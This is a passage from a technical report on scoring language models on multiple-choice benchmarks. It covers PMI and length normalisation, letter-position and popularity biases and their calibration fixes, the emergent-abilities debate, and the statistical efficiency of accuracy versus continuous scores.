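$P(x)$ is the same for every option, so ranking options by PMI is equivalent to ranking them by how probable the question is given each option. The model then assigns a probability to only one string, the question, so different wordings of the answer no longer compete for probability.

Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 16 test sets with eight models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. None of the prompts contained solved examples. Depending on the model, PMI gave the best or equal best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the test sets. These are some of the results for the largest GPT-3, in per cent:

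| Benchmark | Raw sum | Per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The gain on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, is very large. PMI comes last on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, and the paper gives a reason for each. Many correct answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, so their ordinary probability is useful evidence. HellaSwag's wrong answers are often odd regardless of context, and PMI removes the information that would identify them as wrong.

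### Is competition really the cause?

Higher accuracy after PMI doesn't prove that competition between wordings was the problem. Holtzman and colleagues tried to show that it was by reversing the questions in COPA, a test that asks for the more plausible cause or effect. Instead of scoring "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because", they scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so", which makes the scored text the same for both options. In one example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-likelihood from −16 to −20 in the original version, while the reversed version gave −12 for both wordings.

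On the reversed questions, raw scoring, token division and PMI all had identical accuracy. They had to, because the scored text is the same for every option, and a correction that depends only on that text can't change the ranking. The paper presents this agreement as evidence that competition had caused the earlier differences, but a better test is whether raw scoring improved once the competition was gone. It improved for four of the eight models, stayed level for one and got worse for three, including the largest GPT-3 (from 85.2% to 83.6%). The reversed questions read less naturally, which may have hidden some of the benefit, but the evidence is still weaker than the paper suggests.

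Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, looked for a direct measurement. Nobody can list every synonym of an option, so they set an upper limit instead. All the probability lost to other wordings must lie outside the listed options, so it can't exceed 1 minus the total probability of those options. Competition can't have changed the model's answer if

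$$1 - \sum_i P_i < P_{\text{first}} - P_{\text{second}}$$

where the right side is the gap between the two most probable options. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left over. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45. On the plant question, 0.888 is left over and the gap is about 0.031. Competition could therefore have cost the model the right answer, and "CO2" alone would need only slightly more than 3% to make up the difference. The limit is a loose one, though, since much of the remaining probability may belong to text that answers nothing, such as "Plants take in".

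Showing the model the options is the obvious way to reduce competition. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and 1,140 MMLU questions. They used three base models (two sizes of GPT-3 and Meta's OPT 30B) and three models with further training (Google's FLAN-T5 and two later versions of GPT-3). Each prompt had zero to eight solved examples and presented the question alone, with the options in a plain list, or with lettered options.

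The total probability on the options rose as hoped. In the lettered format with one solved example, it was close to 100% for every model. With two examples that showed the options, competition could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' answers. But accuracy often didn't rise too. OPT 30B and the smaller GPT-3 were most accurate when they didn't see the options, and on CommonsenseQA the rank correlation between total probability and accuracy was about −0.9 for both models. For FLAN-T5, the correlation was 1.00 on all three benchmarks.

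In one experiment on MMLU, showing the options without the question raised their total probability from 0% to 67% on average, while accuracy stayed near chance. Adding the question raised the total by only about 3 points but accuracy by about 12. A high total mostly shows that the model has recognised which strings are allowed, which it can do without knowing which one is right.

PMI always improved accuracy in these experiments when the prompt left out the options, but it generally lowered accuracy for the strongest models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend giving base models the question alone, with a PMI correction, and giving instruction-tuned models lettered options, with no correction. They also note that PMI isn't guaranteed to pick the answer that would score highest if the probabilities of all its synonyms were added up, and that it penalises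 answers that fit many questions. For example, "oxygen" may be the right answer to many science questions, so its probability after "Answer:" is high, and PMI penalises it even when it is correct.

### One correction per benchmark

The recommendation to use PMI for base models doesn't hold on every benchmark. Gu and colleagues compared the corrections on a wider set of tests for their paper and evaluation standard, OLMES. The table gives the average percentage cloze accuracy of their 15 base models, with five solved examples in the prompt. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

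| Benchmark | Raw sum | Per token | Per character | PMI | OLMES uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 54.1 | PMI |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 49.0 | PMI |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 68.4 | PMI |
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 | characters |
| SocialIQA | 51.5 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 53.0 | characters |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 70.0 | characters |
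| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 64.1 | characters |
| MMLU | 39.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 42.2 | characters |
| BoolQ | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 70.5 | none |

Compared with raw scoring, PMI scores 21 points higher on OpenBookQA and nearly 13 points lower on PIQA. In PIQA, much of the difference between a sensible solution and a silly one may be how plausible the wording is on its own.

Gu and colleagues use PMI for the three benchmarks whose options tend to contain unexpected words, like "whirlpool bath". They use character division for five others, because it is the best or close to the best there and doesn't need an extra run for the neutral prompt. On MMLU, one of these five, the two corrections tie, so they chose character division to avoid the extra run. BoolQ needs no length correction because its answers, "yes" and "no", are single tokens. The tenth benchmark, WinoGrande, asks which of two words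 fits a gap in a sentence. The model scores the same ending after each word, so no correction can change the result.

On average, these choices scored at most 1.1 points lower per benchmark than picking the best correction for each model separately. However, PMI tended to lose its advantage in the strongest models. On ARC-Challenge, it was the best choice for ten of the 15 models, but the three strongest (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B) did at least as well with character division. The same three did better with character division on CommonsenseQA, where following the standard lowered Llama 3 8B's score by 4.3 points. OpenBookQA is the exception, since Llama 3 70B still scored 14 points higher there with PMI than with character division.

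For strong models, the choice of correction often has no effect on the published score. OLMES reports the better result of the two formats, so Llama 3 8B's score on ARC-Challenge is the 79.3% it gets with letters rather than the 57.1% it gets in cloze format. The corrections matter most for small models and for benchmarks such as HellaSwag, where cloze scoring is still competitive. Developers still use the OLMES scheme in these cases. For example, *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), a paper on training methods, uses the same split between character division and PMI.

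### acc and acc_norm

The LM Evaluation Harness generally reports both acc, which uses the sum of the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, and acc_norm, which uses that sum divided by the answer's length in bytes. It doesn't divide by the number of tokens because EleutherAI objects to scores that depend on the tokenizer.

Readers need to check whether a score is acc or acc_norm. In Gu and colleagues' averages, the same models score 57.5% on HellaSwag with raw sums (acc) and 74.5% with character division (acc_norm). Anyone comparing acc from one report with acc_norm from another could mistake that 17-point difference for progress. Using acc_norm throughout doesn't make results comparable with OLMES, which uses PMI for OpenBookQA and gives scores nearly 12 points higher on average on that benchmark.

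### Is the most accurate correction the best one?

People first chose many of these conventions because they gave the highest accuracy. GPT-3's developers used a PMI-like correction on only three benchmarks, ARC, OpenBookQA and the reading test RACE, and EleutherAI notes that the developers gave no reason except that it improved performance. Qian and colleagues similarly object that OLMES relies on convention and accuracy without testing how much useful signal each setting provides.

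On BoolQ, dividing scores by the number of characters can raise accuracy for a bad reason. "Yes" has one more letter than "no", so the division shrinks its negative score more and favors it. If a model scores "yes" at −0.8 and "no" at −0.6, the corrected scores are −0.267 and −0.300, and the answer changes to "yes". Most BoolQ answers are "yes", so this bias can raise accuracy, as it did for the small model Pythia 1B, from 56.6% to 61.1%. Gu and colleagues reject the correction here despite the higher scores, which suggests that they don't consider higher accuracy a sufficient reason to use it.

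A correction can also raise every model's score without making the models easier to tell apart. On ARC-Easy, character division gives the highest average accuracy, but the best of the 15 models scores only 26.2 points above the worst. With token division, the average is two points lower and the gap is 29.5 points. A wide gap is more useful than a high average to a developer choosing between two models, but it isn't enough to make a score informative, because the scores may also be noisier.

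Higher accuracy helps when it lifts a model above chance. Pythia 1B gets 20.2% on OpenBookQA with raw sums, which is below the chance level of 25%, and 40.4% with PMI. That advantage may not last as models improve. Qian and colleagues compared methods by how far scores rise above chance relative to their noise. PMI beat the alternatives 66% of the time with models of two billion parameters, but 17% of the time with models of seven billion or more. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho et al., 2026) finds that dividing by length leaves scores vulnerable to superficial features of the options.

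## How can a score discount a preference for certain letters or options?

In the lettered format, a model may favour "A", or the last option, regardless of the question. In any format, it may also favour an option for its content, for example because it is a famous name. Either preference can make the model miss questions it could otherwise answer, or get others right by luck.

### How strong is the preference for letters?

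The usual test puts the correct answer at A in every question, then at B, C and D, and compares the four accuracies. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found that Llama 30B scored 68.2% on MMLU with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with them all at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 60.9% at D to 74.2% at C.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same test on newer models, which wrote out their answers. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst positions on MMLU, with the models' long-reasoning modes switched off.

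| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The paper concludes that larger models have less of this preference. The smallest model is the most affected, but Qwen3 235B has a wider accuracy gap between answer positions than Qwen3 32B when it answers directly. Reasoning before the answer seems to help more reliably than size. DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost equally accurate at every position with its long-reasoning mode on. The gaps can be much wider outside English, even with step-by-step answers. GPT-5.2's was 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3 32B's was 29.5 points in Arabic.

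The favoured position also differs between models. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models tended to choose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), some models avoided D.

A model may choose D too often because of the letter or because it comes last in the list. Zheng and colleagues separated the two causes by shuffling the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, and by removing them. They measured the preference by recall, which for the letter A is the share of questions with correct answer A that the model gets right. A model with no preference should have similar recall for all four letters. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation of the four recalls was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so the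 letters were the main cause. The results for other models were less clear. Removing the letters lowered the standard deviation only from 8.5 to 7.0 for Llama 30B, and raised it from 7.5 to 9.6 for Llama 2 13B. For these open models, removing the letters also meant scoring the options' full text with length normalisation, so the changes may not be due to the letters alone.

A strong preference needn't distort a benchmark's average much. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that favors A gains on questions where A is correct and loses on others. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge* reports that accuracy in the original order was very close to the average over all four positions. But the preference still adds errors, and a small test can have an uneven answer key. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system answering questions about scientific papers chose D 22 times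 in 50, which readers couldn't tell from its accuracy of 84%.

### When an option is famous

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, studied a preference based on an option's content. They took factual questions from four existing datasets, had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each, and measured each answer's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. They then built six versions of each question: one with random distractors, one with only distractors more popular than the correct answer, one with only less popular distractors, two that mix levels of popularity, and one in which the correct option is "None of the above".

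The paper's headline figure is that models choose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time when all the distractors are more popular than the correct answer. But every wrong answer in that version is a popular one, so the figure is little more than an error rate. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the 22 open models in the study, chooses popular but wrong answers 66.0% of the time and gets 68.9% of the questions wrong. The strong negative correlation between being right and choosing a popular option (−0.89 for the same model) also arises partly because every wrong answer is popular.

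Accuracy is a better guide, since the question and the correct answer stay the same while the distractors change. These are percentages for 874 questions from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts:

| Model | Random distractors | All more popular | All less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
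| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

Popular distractors didn't lower the four small models' scores, and Gemma scored higher with them. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a world-famous name may be easier to rule out than a plausible obscure one. The two stronger models lost 6 to 7 points, which is evidence of a preference, but the effect is far smaller than the headline implies.

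The PopDebias correction lowers an option's probability according to its page views, with a strength fitted on a small labelled sample. It raises accuracy by 21 to 34 points for four models on the version with popular distractors. But a rule that ignored the question and always picked the least popular option would score 100% on that version, so the gain is weak evidence that the correction would help on an ordinary benchmark.

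### Measuring the preference and dividing it out

Most corrections for letter preference estimate how probable each letter is regardless of the question, then divide the letter's probability on a given question by that estimate. They are forms of bias calibration and differ mainly in where the estimate comes from.

Contextual calibration, from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), estimates the model's preference using a prompt with no real question. The tester keeps the instructions and solved examples, replaces the question with "N/A", and records the probability of each answer. In one of the paper's tests, GPT-3 had to label film reviews as positive or negative. When the review was "N/A", it gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, whereas an unbiased model would give 50%.

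Suppose a model gives the answer letters the probabilities below. The first column is for a real question, and the second is for a content-free prompt.

| Letter | Real question | Content-free prompt | Ratio | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.75 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

The model's choice moves from A to B because the question makes A less probable than it is with no question, and makes B much more probable.

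The estimate holds only for the prompt that produced it, because solved examples also create preferences. When Zhao and colleagues showed a small version of GPT-3 three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. They averaged the results from three content-free inputs ("N/A", a mask marker and an empty string), so the correction needs three extra runs for each set of examples, regardless of the number of questions. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 points, but they tested it on text classification, fact retrieval and information extraction, with GPT-2 and GPT-3. In a lettered exam, the tester would also have to blank out the options.

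A content-free prompt can also introduce a bias of its own. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, so the model tends to answer yes.

Batch calibration avoids this by using the real questions. It averages each letter's probability over a batch of *M* questions and divides by the average:

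$$\text{score}_i(x) = \frac{p_i(x)}{\bar p_i} \qquad\qquad \bar p_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_i(x_m)$$

If the averages for the four letters were 0.36, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.20, the options in the question above would score 1.11, 1.59, 0.68 and 0.50, and B would again score highest. This needs no extra runs, because the tester already has every number.

The method assumes that the correct answers are spread about evenly across the letters. MMLU is close enough, with 23% of its answers at A and 27% at D. In a yes-or-no test where 62% of the answers are "yes", even a perfect model would give "yes" an average probability of 0.62, and the correction would treat this as bias. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.55 on a question, its answer would flip to "no". A question's score also depends on which other questions are in the batch.

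### Changing the order of the options

Another approach is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders and average the probabilities that each option receives. With four options, four rotations place every option beside every letter once, which takes four times as many queries as asking once. Using all 24 possible orders takes 24 times as many. If a model returns only text, the tester can take a majority vote instead. *PageRecall* used a majority vote over three orders and raised accuracy on its development questions from 85.4% to 90.2%, but the whole gain came from two changed answers.

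Zheng and colleagues devised a cheaper method, PriDe, which runs the rotations on only a few questions. It assumes that a letter's probability is proportional to the model's preference for that letter multiplied by its belief in the option beside it. The steps are:

1. Pick a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and run each in all *n* rotations.
2. For each letter *d*, average the log probability over the rotations. Every option has stood beside the letter once, so the options' content adds the same amount to every letter, and the differences that remain are letter preference:

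$$\text{prior}(d) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \log p_r(d)\right)$$

3. Average these priors over the sample.
4. Run every other question once, in its original order, and divide its letter probabilities by the average prior.

A two-option question shows why this works. Suppose the model gives A 0.80 and B 0.20 when carbon dioxide is at A, and 0.50 each when carbon dioxide is at B. The geometric means are 0.632 for A and 0.316 for B, which rescale to a prior of two thirds for A and one third for B. Dividing each letter's probability by its prior and rescaling gives carbon dioxide 0.67 in both orders. Averaging carbon dioxide's probability across the two orders gives a similar 0.65. The method needs no answer key, and because a letter normally keeps its place in the list, the prior also captures position preferences.

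For a benchmark of 1,000 four-option questions that share one prompt, the corrections cost:

| Method | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| No correction, or batch calibration | 1,000 |
| Contextual calibration, three content-free inputs | 1,003 |
| PriDe, 5% sample | 1,150 |
| Four rotations | 4,000 |
| All 24 orders | 24,000 |

Rotating the options takes extra runs but raises accuracy more than PriDe does. Over 20 models from 2023, with no solved examples, the four rotations raised average accuracy on MMLU by 4.9 points and PriDe raised it by 1.2. On ARC-Challenge, the gains were 5.7 and 1.3 points. The rotations also reduced the standard deviation of the recalls on ARC-Challenge by 8.6 points, and PriDe reduced it by 5.6. PriDe therefore removed about two thirds as much letter preference as rotation did, but gave less than a quarter of the accuracy gain. Some of rotation's benefit probably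 comes from averaging four attempts at the question, which would help even a model with no letter preference. A tester who rotates the options is therefore measuring a slightly stronger system than the one people will use.

PriDe can also do harm when there is little to correct. On ARC-Challenge, it raised Llama 2 70B's standard deviation from 2.3 points to 5.2. It also doesn't correct for the content of the options. When Abdallah and colleagues applied it to the questions with popular distractors, accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +0.9 points. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses PriDe as a baseline for a different approach, training the model until the preference goes away. That may give users a better model, but it doesn't help someone score an existing one.

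### Scoring what the question adds

To discount an option's content without page views, a tester can use the model's own log-likelihood for the option without the question. PMI subtracts it, which penalises answers that are common for good reason. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *ANPMI*, explain part of the problem. An option's probability can't exceed 1, so a common option has less room to improve. On the plant question, carbon dioxide starts at −9.0 nats and can gain at most 9.0, but oxygen starts at −7.0 and can gain only 7.0. Their score divides the gain by the most it could have been. With $\ell_i^0$ for the log-likelihood without the question,

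$$\text{ANPMI}_i = \frac{\ell_i - \ell_i^0}{-\ell_i^0} = 1 - \frac{\ell_i}{\ell_i^0}$$

| Option | PMI | Largest possible PMI | ANPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| carbon dioxide (correct) | 5.5 | 9.0 | 0.611 |
| oxygen | 4.2 | 7.0 | 0.600 |
| nitrogen | 3.5 | 7.5 | 0.467 |
| water vapour | 3.5 | 9.5 | 0.368 |

Carbon dioxide still has the highest score, but by a small margin. The right-hand form of the formula shows that ANPMI works much like length normalisation, except that it measures an option's "length" by how improbable the option was to begin with. ANPMI needs the same second set of runs as PMI.

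Cho and colleagues also measured how often the options, rather than the question, decide the answer. They split the gap in log-likelihood between the model's two most probable options into the part that exists without the question and the part the question adds. On the plant question, oxygen leads carbon dioxide by 2.0 nats without the question, and adding the question narrows that lead by only 1.3, so familiarity decides the result. If the two parts mattered equally, familiarity would be the larger part about half the time. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, it was larger in 65% of HellaSwag questions and 72% of PIQA questions, both in cloze format. It was larger in 49% of questions on LogiQA, a logic test in hybrid format, and 16% on MMLU, in lettered format. The benchmarks differ in more than format, but the pattern fits the idea that familiar wording matters less when the model only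 has to name a letter.

PMI can overcorrect when it scores letters. "A" is a common English word, so its probability after an empty prompt is higher than that of the other letters. PMI corrects for this as if it were a preference for option A, and Llama 3.1 8B then picks A for only 12% of MMLU questions, although A is correct for 23%. ANPMI raises the figure to 18%. The probability after an empty prompt reflects how common a letter is in ordinary text, which is weak evidence of how much the model favors that letter in an exam. A prompt that keeps the list of options and removes only the question would be a better baseline.

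Cho et al. presented ANPMI's successor, NPSQ (Normalized Probability Shift by the Question), at the ICLR conference in 2026. Like ANPMI, it is a normalised measure of how far the question shifts an option's probability. They call a model's tendency to choose an answer based more on the options than on understanding the question "choice sensitivity". In cloze, lettered and hybrid formats, they found that NPSQ, unlike scores based on log-likelihood, stays stable when the answer options change.

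### Do these scores measure understanding better?

Both papers present their scores as better measures of comprehension. In one ANPMI experiment, removing the question lowers accuracy to about the chance level on most benchmarks. Any model would get the same result, because without a question every option's ANPMI is zero by definition, and the software breaks the tie by taking the first option. All three models tested therefore score 25.04% on HellaSwag and 0% on SciQ, a science test whose correct answer always comes last in the software's list.

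NPSQ's stability is better evidence because the score could have failed that test, but a score can also be stable because it leaves out information. To show that NPSQ measures understanding, one would want it to agree more closely than ordinary accuracy does with an outside measure, such as whether the model can answer the same questions without options.

A preference for an option may not always be a fault. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, with no solved examples. The first two columns use length normalisation.

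| Benchmark | Options only | With the question | PMI | ANPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 54.7 | 79.3 | 62.3 | 73.7 |
| PIQA | 71.8 | 81.0 | 68.6 | 77.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 33.8 | 79.6 | 68.1 | 81.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 28.8 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 57.9 |

On PIQA, the model picks the right solution 72% of the time without seeing the goal. Some of this may come from accidental clues in how people wrote the wrong solutions. But some wrong solutions are presumably bad ideas whatever the goal, and recognising them is physical common sense, which PIQA is supposed to test. ANPMI discounts both kinds of evidence, and accuracy under it is 3 points lower. The case for a correction is stronger for HellaSwag's machine-written endings, because rejecting an ending that is odd in itself is little evidence that the model understood the scene. On the two ARC sets, where the options alone reveal much less about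 the answer, ANPMI gives the highest accuracy of the three scores that use the question.

Cho, So and Lee accept that their score, ANPMI, is wrong for some tests, such as ToxiGen, which checks whether a model avoids harmful statements. A model that gives such statements a low probability under every prompt is behaving well, but ANPMI would remove this tendency from its score. For most benchmarks, it seems safer to report ordinary accuracy with the options-only figure beside it, so that readers can see how much the question added and judge for themselves which knowledge should count.

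## What does accuracy throw away, and when does it matter?

Log-likelihood is converted first to answer probability, then to probability among the options, and finally to accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how each step weakens the relationship between a model's score and the computing power used to train it. Developers care about this relationship because they want to predict a large model's results from those of small models.

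The study used five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), none larger than 13 billion parameters, and twelve benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag, PIQA and MMLU. For some families it used models of different sizes, and for others it used checkpoints from one training run. For each question, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between score and training compute across a family. A rank correlation of 1 means that the score rises with every increase in compute.

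On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Converting the log-likelihood to a probability left the rank correlations unchanged because it keeps the models in the same order. Dividing that probability by the total probability of all the options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, but switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The scores ranked in this order by correlation in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic.

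### Why 0.4 can be right or wrong

The big drop comes when the distractors enter the calculation. As a model learns more science, it may assign more probability to both "carbon dioxide" and "oxygen" as replies to the plant question. The two probabilities tend to rise together, but only loosely. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for any given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the distractors could vary by many orders of magnitude.

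When the correct one of four options has between 0.25 and 0.5 of the probability among them, whether the model gets the question right depends on how the distractors split the rest. If the correct option has 0.4, for example, the model is right when each distractor has 0.2 but wrong when one distractor has all 0.6. The model is always right if the correct option's share is above 0.5, and always wrong if it is below 0.25. In the plant question, the correct option has 0.270, and the model gets it wrong because oxygen has 0.544.

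The Brier score is continuous, so it avoids the final rounding to right or wrong, but it can't recover the information lost when the options' probabilities are converted to shares of their total. Those shares stay the same if every option's probability falls tenfold.

Part of the last drop, from probability among the options to accuracy, is simple arithmetic. On a single question, accuracy is either 0 or 1. Imagine a question that every checkpoint gets wrong up to some level of compute and every later checkpoint gets right. With many checkpoints, the rank correlation is about

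$$\sqrt{3r(1-r)}$$

where *r* is the share of checkpoints that get it right. Even this ideal question can't score above 0.87, and it passes 0.75 only if the change comes in the middle half of the checkpoints. The drop from 90% to 40% has no such explanation, because both of those scores are continuous.

Answer probability's close relationship with compute doesn't make it a good measure of knowledge, because it misses any improvement that comes only from ruling out distractors. The probabilities a model gives the distractors make its score harder to forecast, but whether it picks the right answer depends on them.

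### The dispute over emergent abilities

An earlier argument about sudden jumps in ability involved the same steps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and used MMLU as one of their examples. Versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ scored well above chance. Extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted this improvement.

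Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of score had created most of the jumps. They found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scores: multiple-choice accuracy and exact match, which requires a written answer to be identical to the target. On tasks where the accuracy of Google's LaMDA models had jumped, the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score instead.

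*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the mechanism as a threshold applied to a continuous score. If a model's margin on a group of similar questions rises from −3 to −0.1 nats, accuracy on them stays at zero, but a further rise of 0.2 nats makes all the answers correct.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the log-likelihood of the correct answer improved with scale while accuracy or exact match was still close to its floor. On the three multiple-choice tasks among them, the log-likelihoods of the correct and incorrect options moved together at first, then separated at the scale where accuracy rose. The smooth curve for the correct answer therefore didn't show when accuracy would start to improve, because that also depended on the incorrect options.

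In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text. They compared the models' benchmark results with their pre-training loss, the average negative log-likelihood per token on the training text. Accuracy on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The probability of the correct choice began to rise at about the same point, so a continuous score didn't remove the threshold. Accuracy on the reading test RACE, which used a similar prompt, rose from the start, so they suggest that MMLU and C-Eval are simply harder.

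The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this needn't mean the models were getting better at the task. On four-option questions, a model that puts all its probability on a random letter averages a Brier score of 1.5, while one that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75. A model that is only guessing can therefore halve its score by spreading its probability, without any new knowledge.

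The 2023 paper also relied partly on a formula for detecting jumps, which divides the total improvement by the typical step between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, below the 2023 paper's threshold, although the last step is plainly a jump.

Positions in the dispute have since become less absolute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported sharp transitions but not all, since researchers have also found them in continuous scores, in the losses on single examples and inside the models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for example, reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. When an accuracy curve is flat, a continuous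 score is worth checking, but it may be flat too.

### When is accuracy noisier than the margin?

Although accuracy discards the size of each margin, it doesn't always require more questions than the average margin does. A short calculation shows when it requires more.

Suppose a benchmark's *n* questions are an independent random sample from a large pool. The model is right whenever the correct option's margin is positive, so its accuracy *p* is the share of positive margins. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the margins and *f*(0) their density at zero, which is high when many margins are close to zero. Suppose also that a slightly better model has every margin higher by the same small amount δ.

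The mean margin rises by δ, and its standard error is $s/\sqrt{n}$. Accuracy rises by about *f*(0)δ, because only the questions with margins just below zero change from wrong to right, and its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing each rise by its standard error gives

$$\text{mean margin: } \frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{s} \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy: } \frac{f(0)\,\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

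The relative efficiency of accuracy is the square of the second divided by the first:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{s^2 f(0)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

An efficiency of 0.64 means accuracy on 1,000 questions detects the improvement about as well as the mean margin does on 640. The table gives the result for two distributions of margins, the normal and the Laplace. The Laplace has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, so it has more margins near zero and more very large ones.

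| Accuracy | Normal margins | Laplace margins |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 84.1% | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 97.7% | 0.13 | 0.05 |

If margins are normally distributed, accuracy is always less efficient than the mean margin, and it becomes very inefficient near the top of the scale. At 97.7% accuracy, hardly any questions have margins close enough to zero for a small improvement to change the answer, so matching the mean margin would take nearly eight times as many questions.

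If margins follow a Laplace distribution centred on zero, accuracy needs half as many questions as the mean margin to detect the same small shift in margins. A few questions with huge margins make the mean unstable, whereas accuracy counts each question only as right or wrong. With Laplace margins, accuracy is the better score whenever it lies between one third and two thirds. Long options could well produce heavy tails in practice, since one very improbable token can change a summed log-likelihood by several nats. Probability among the options is a possible compromise because it is continuous but stays between 0 and 1.

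Real improvements don't raise the margin on every question equally. More training on chemistry may raise the margins on chemistry questions and leave those on law questions unchanged. The formula therefore helps explain what makes accuracy noisy, but a developer choosing a score for a particular benchmark would do better to compare measured signal-to-noise ratios.

### Standard errors

The same assumption of independently sampled questions gives the usual standard error for accuracy. For a test of 1,165 questions and an accuracy of 40%, it is

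$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{1165}} = 0.014$$

or 1.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 37.2% to 42.8%. The byte model's lead over the token model on ARC, mentioned at the start of this report, was also 1.4 points, which would be only about one standard error on a test of this size.

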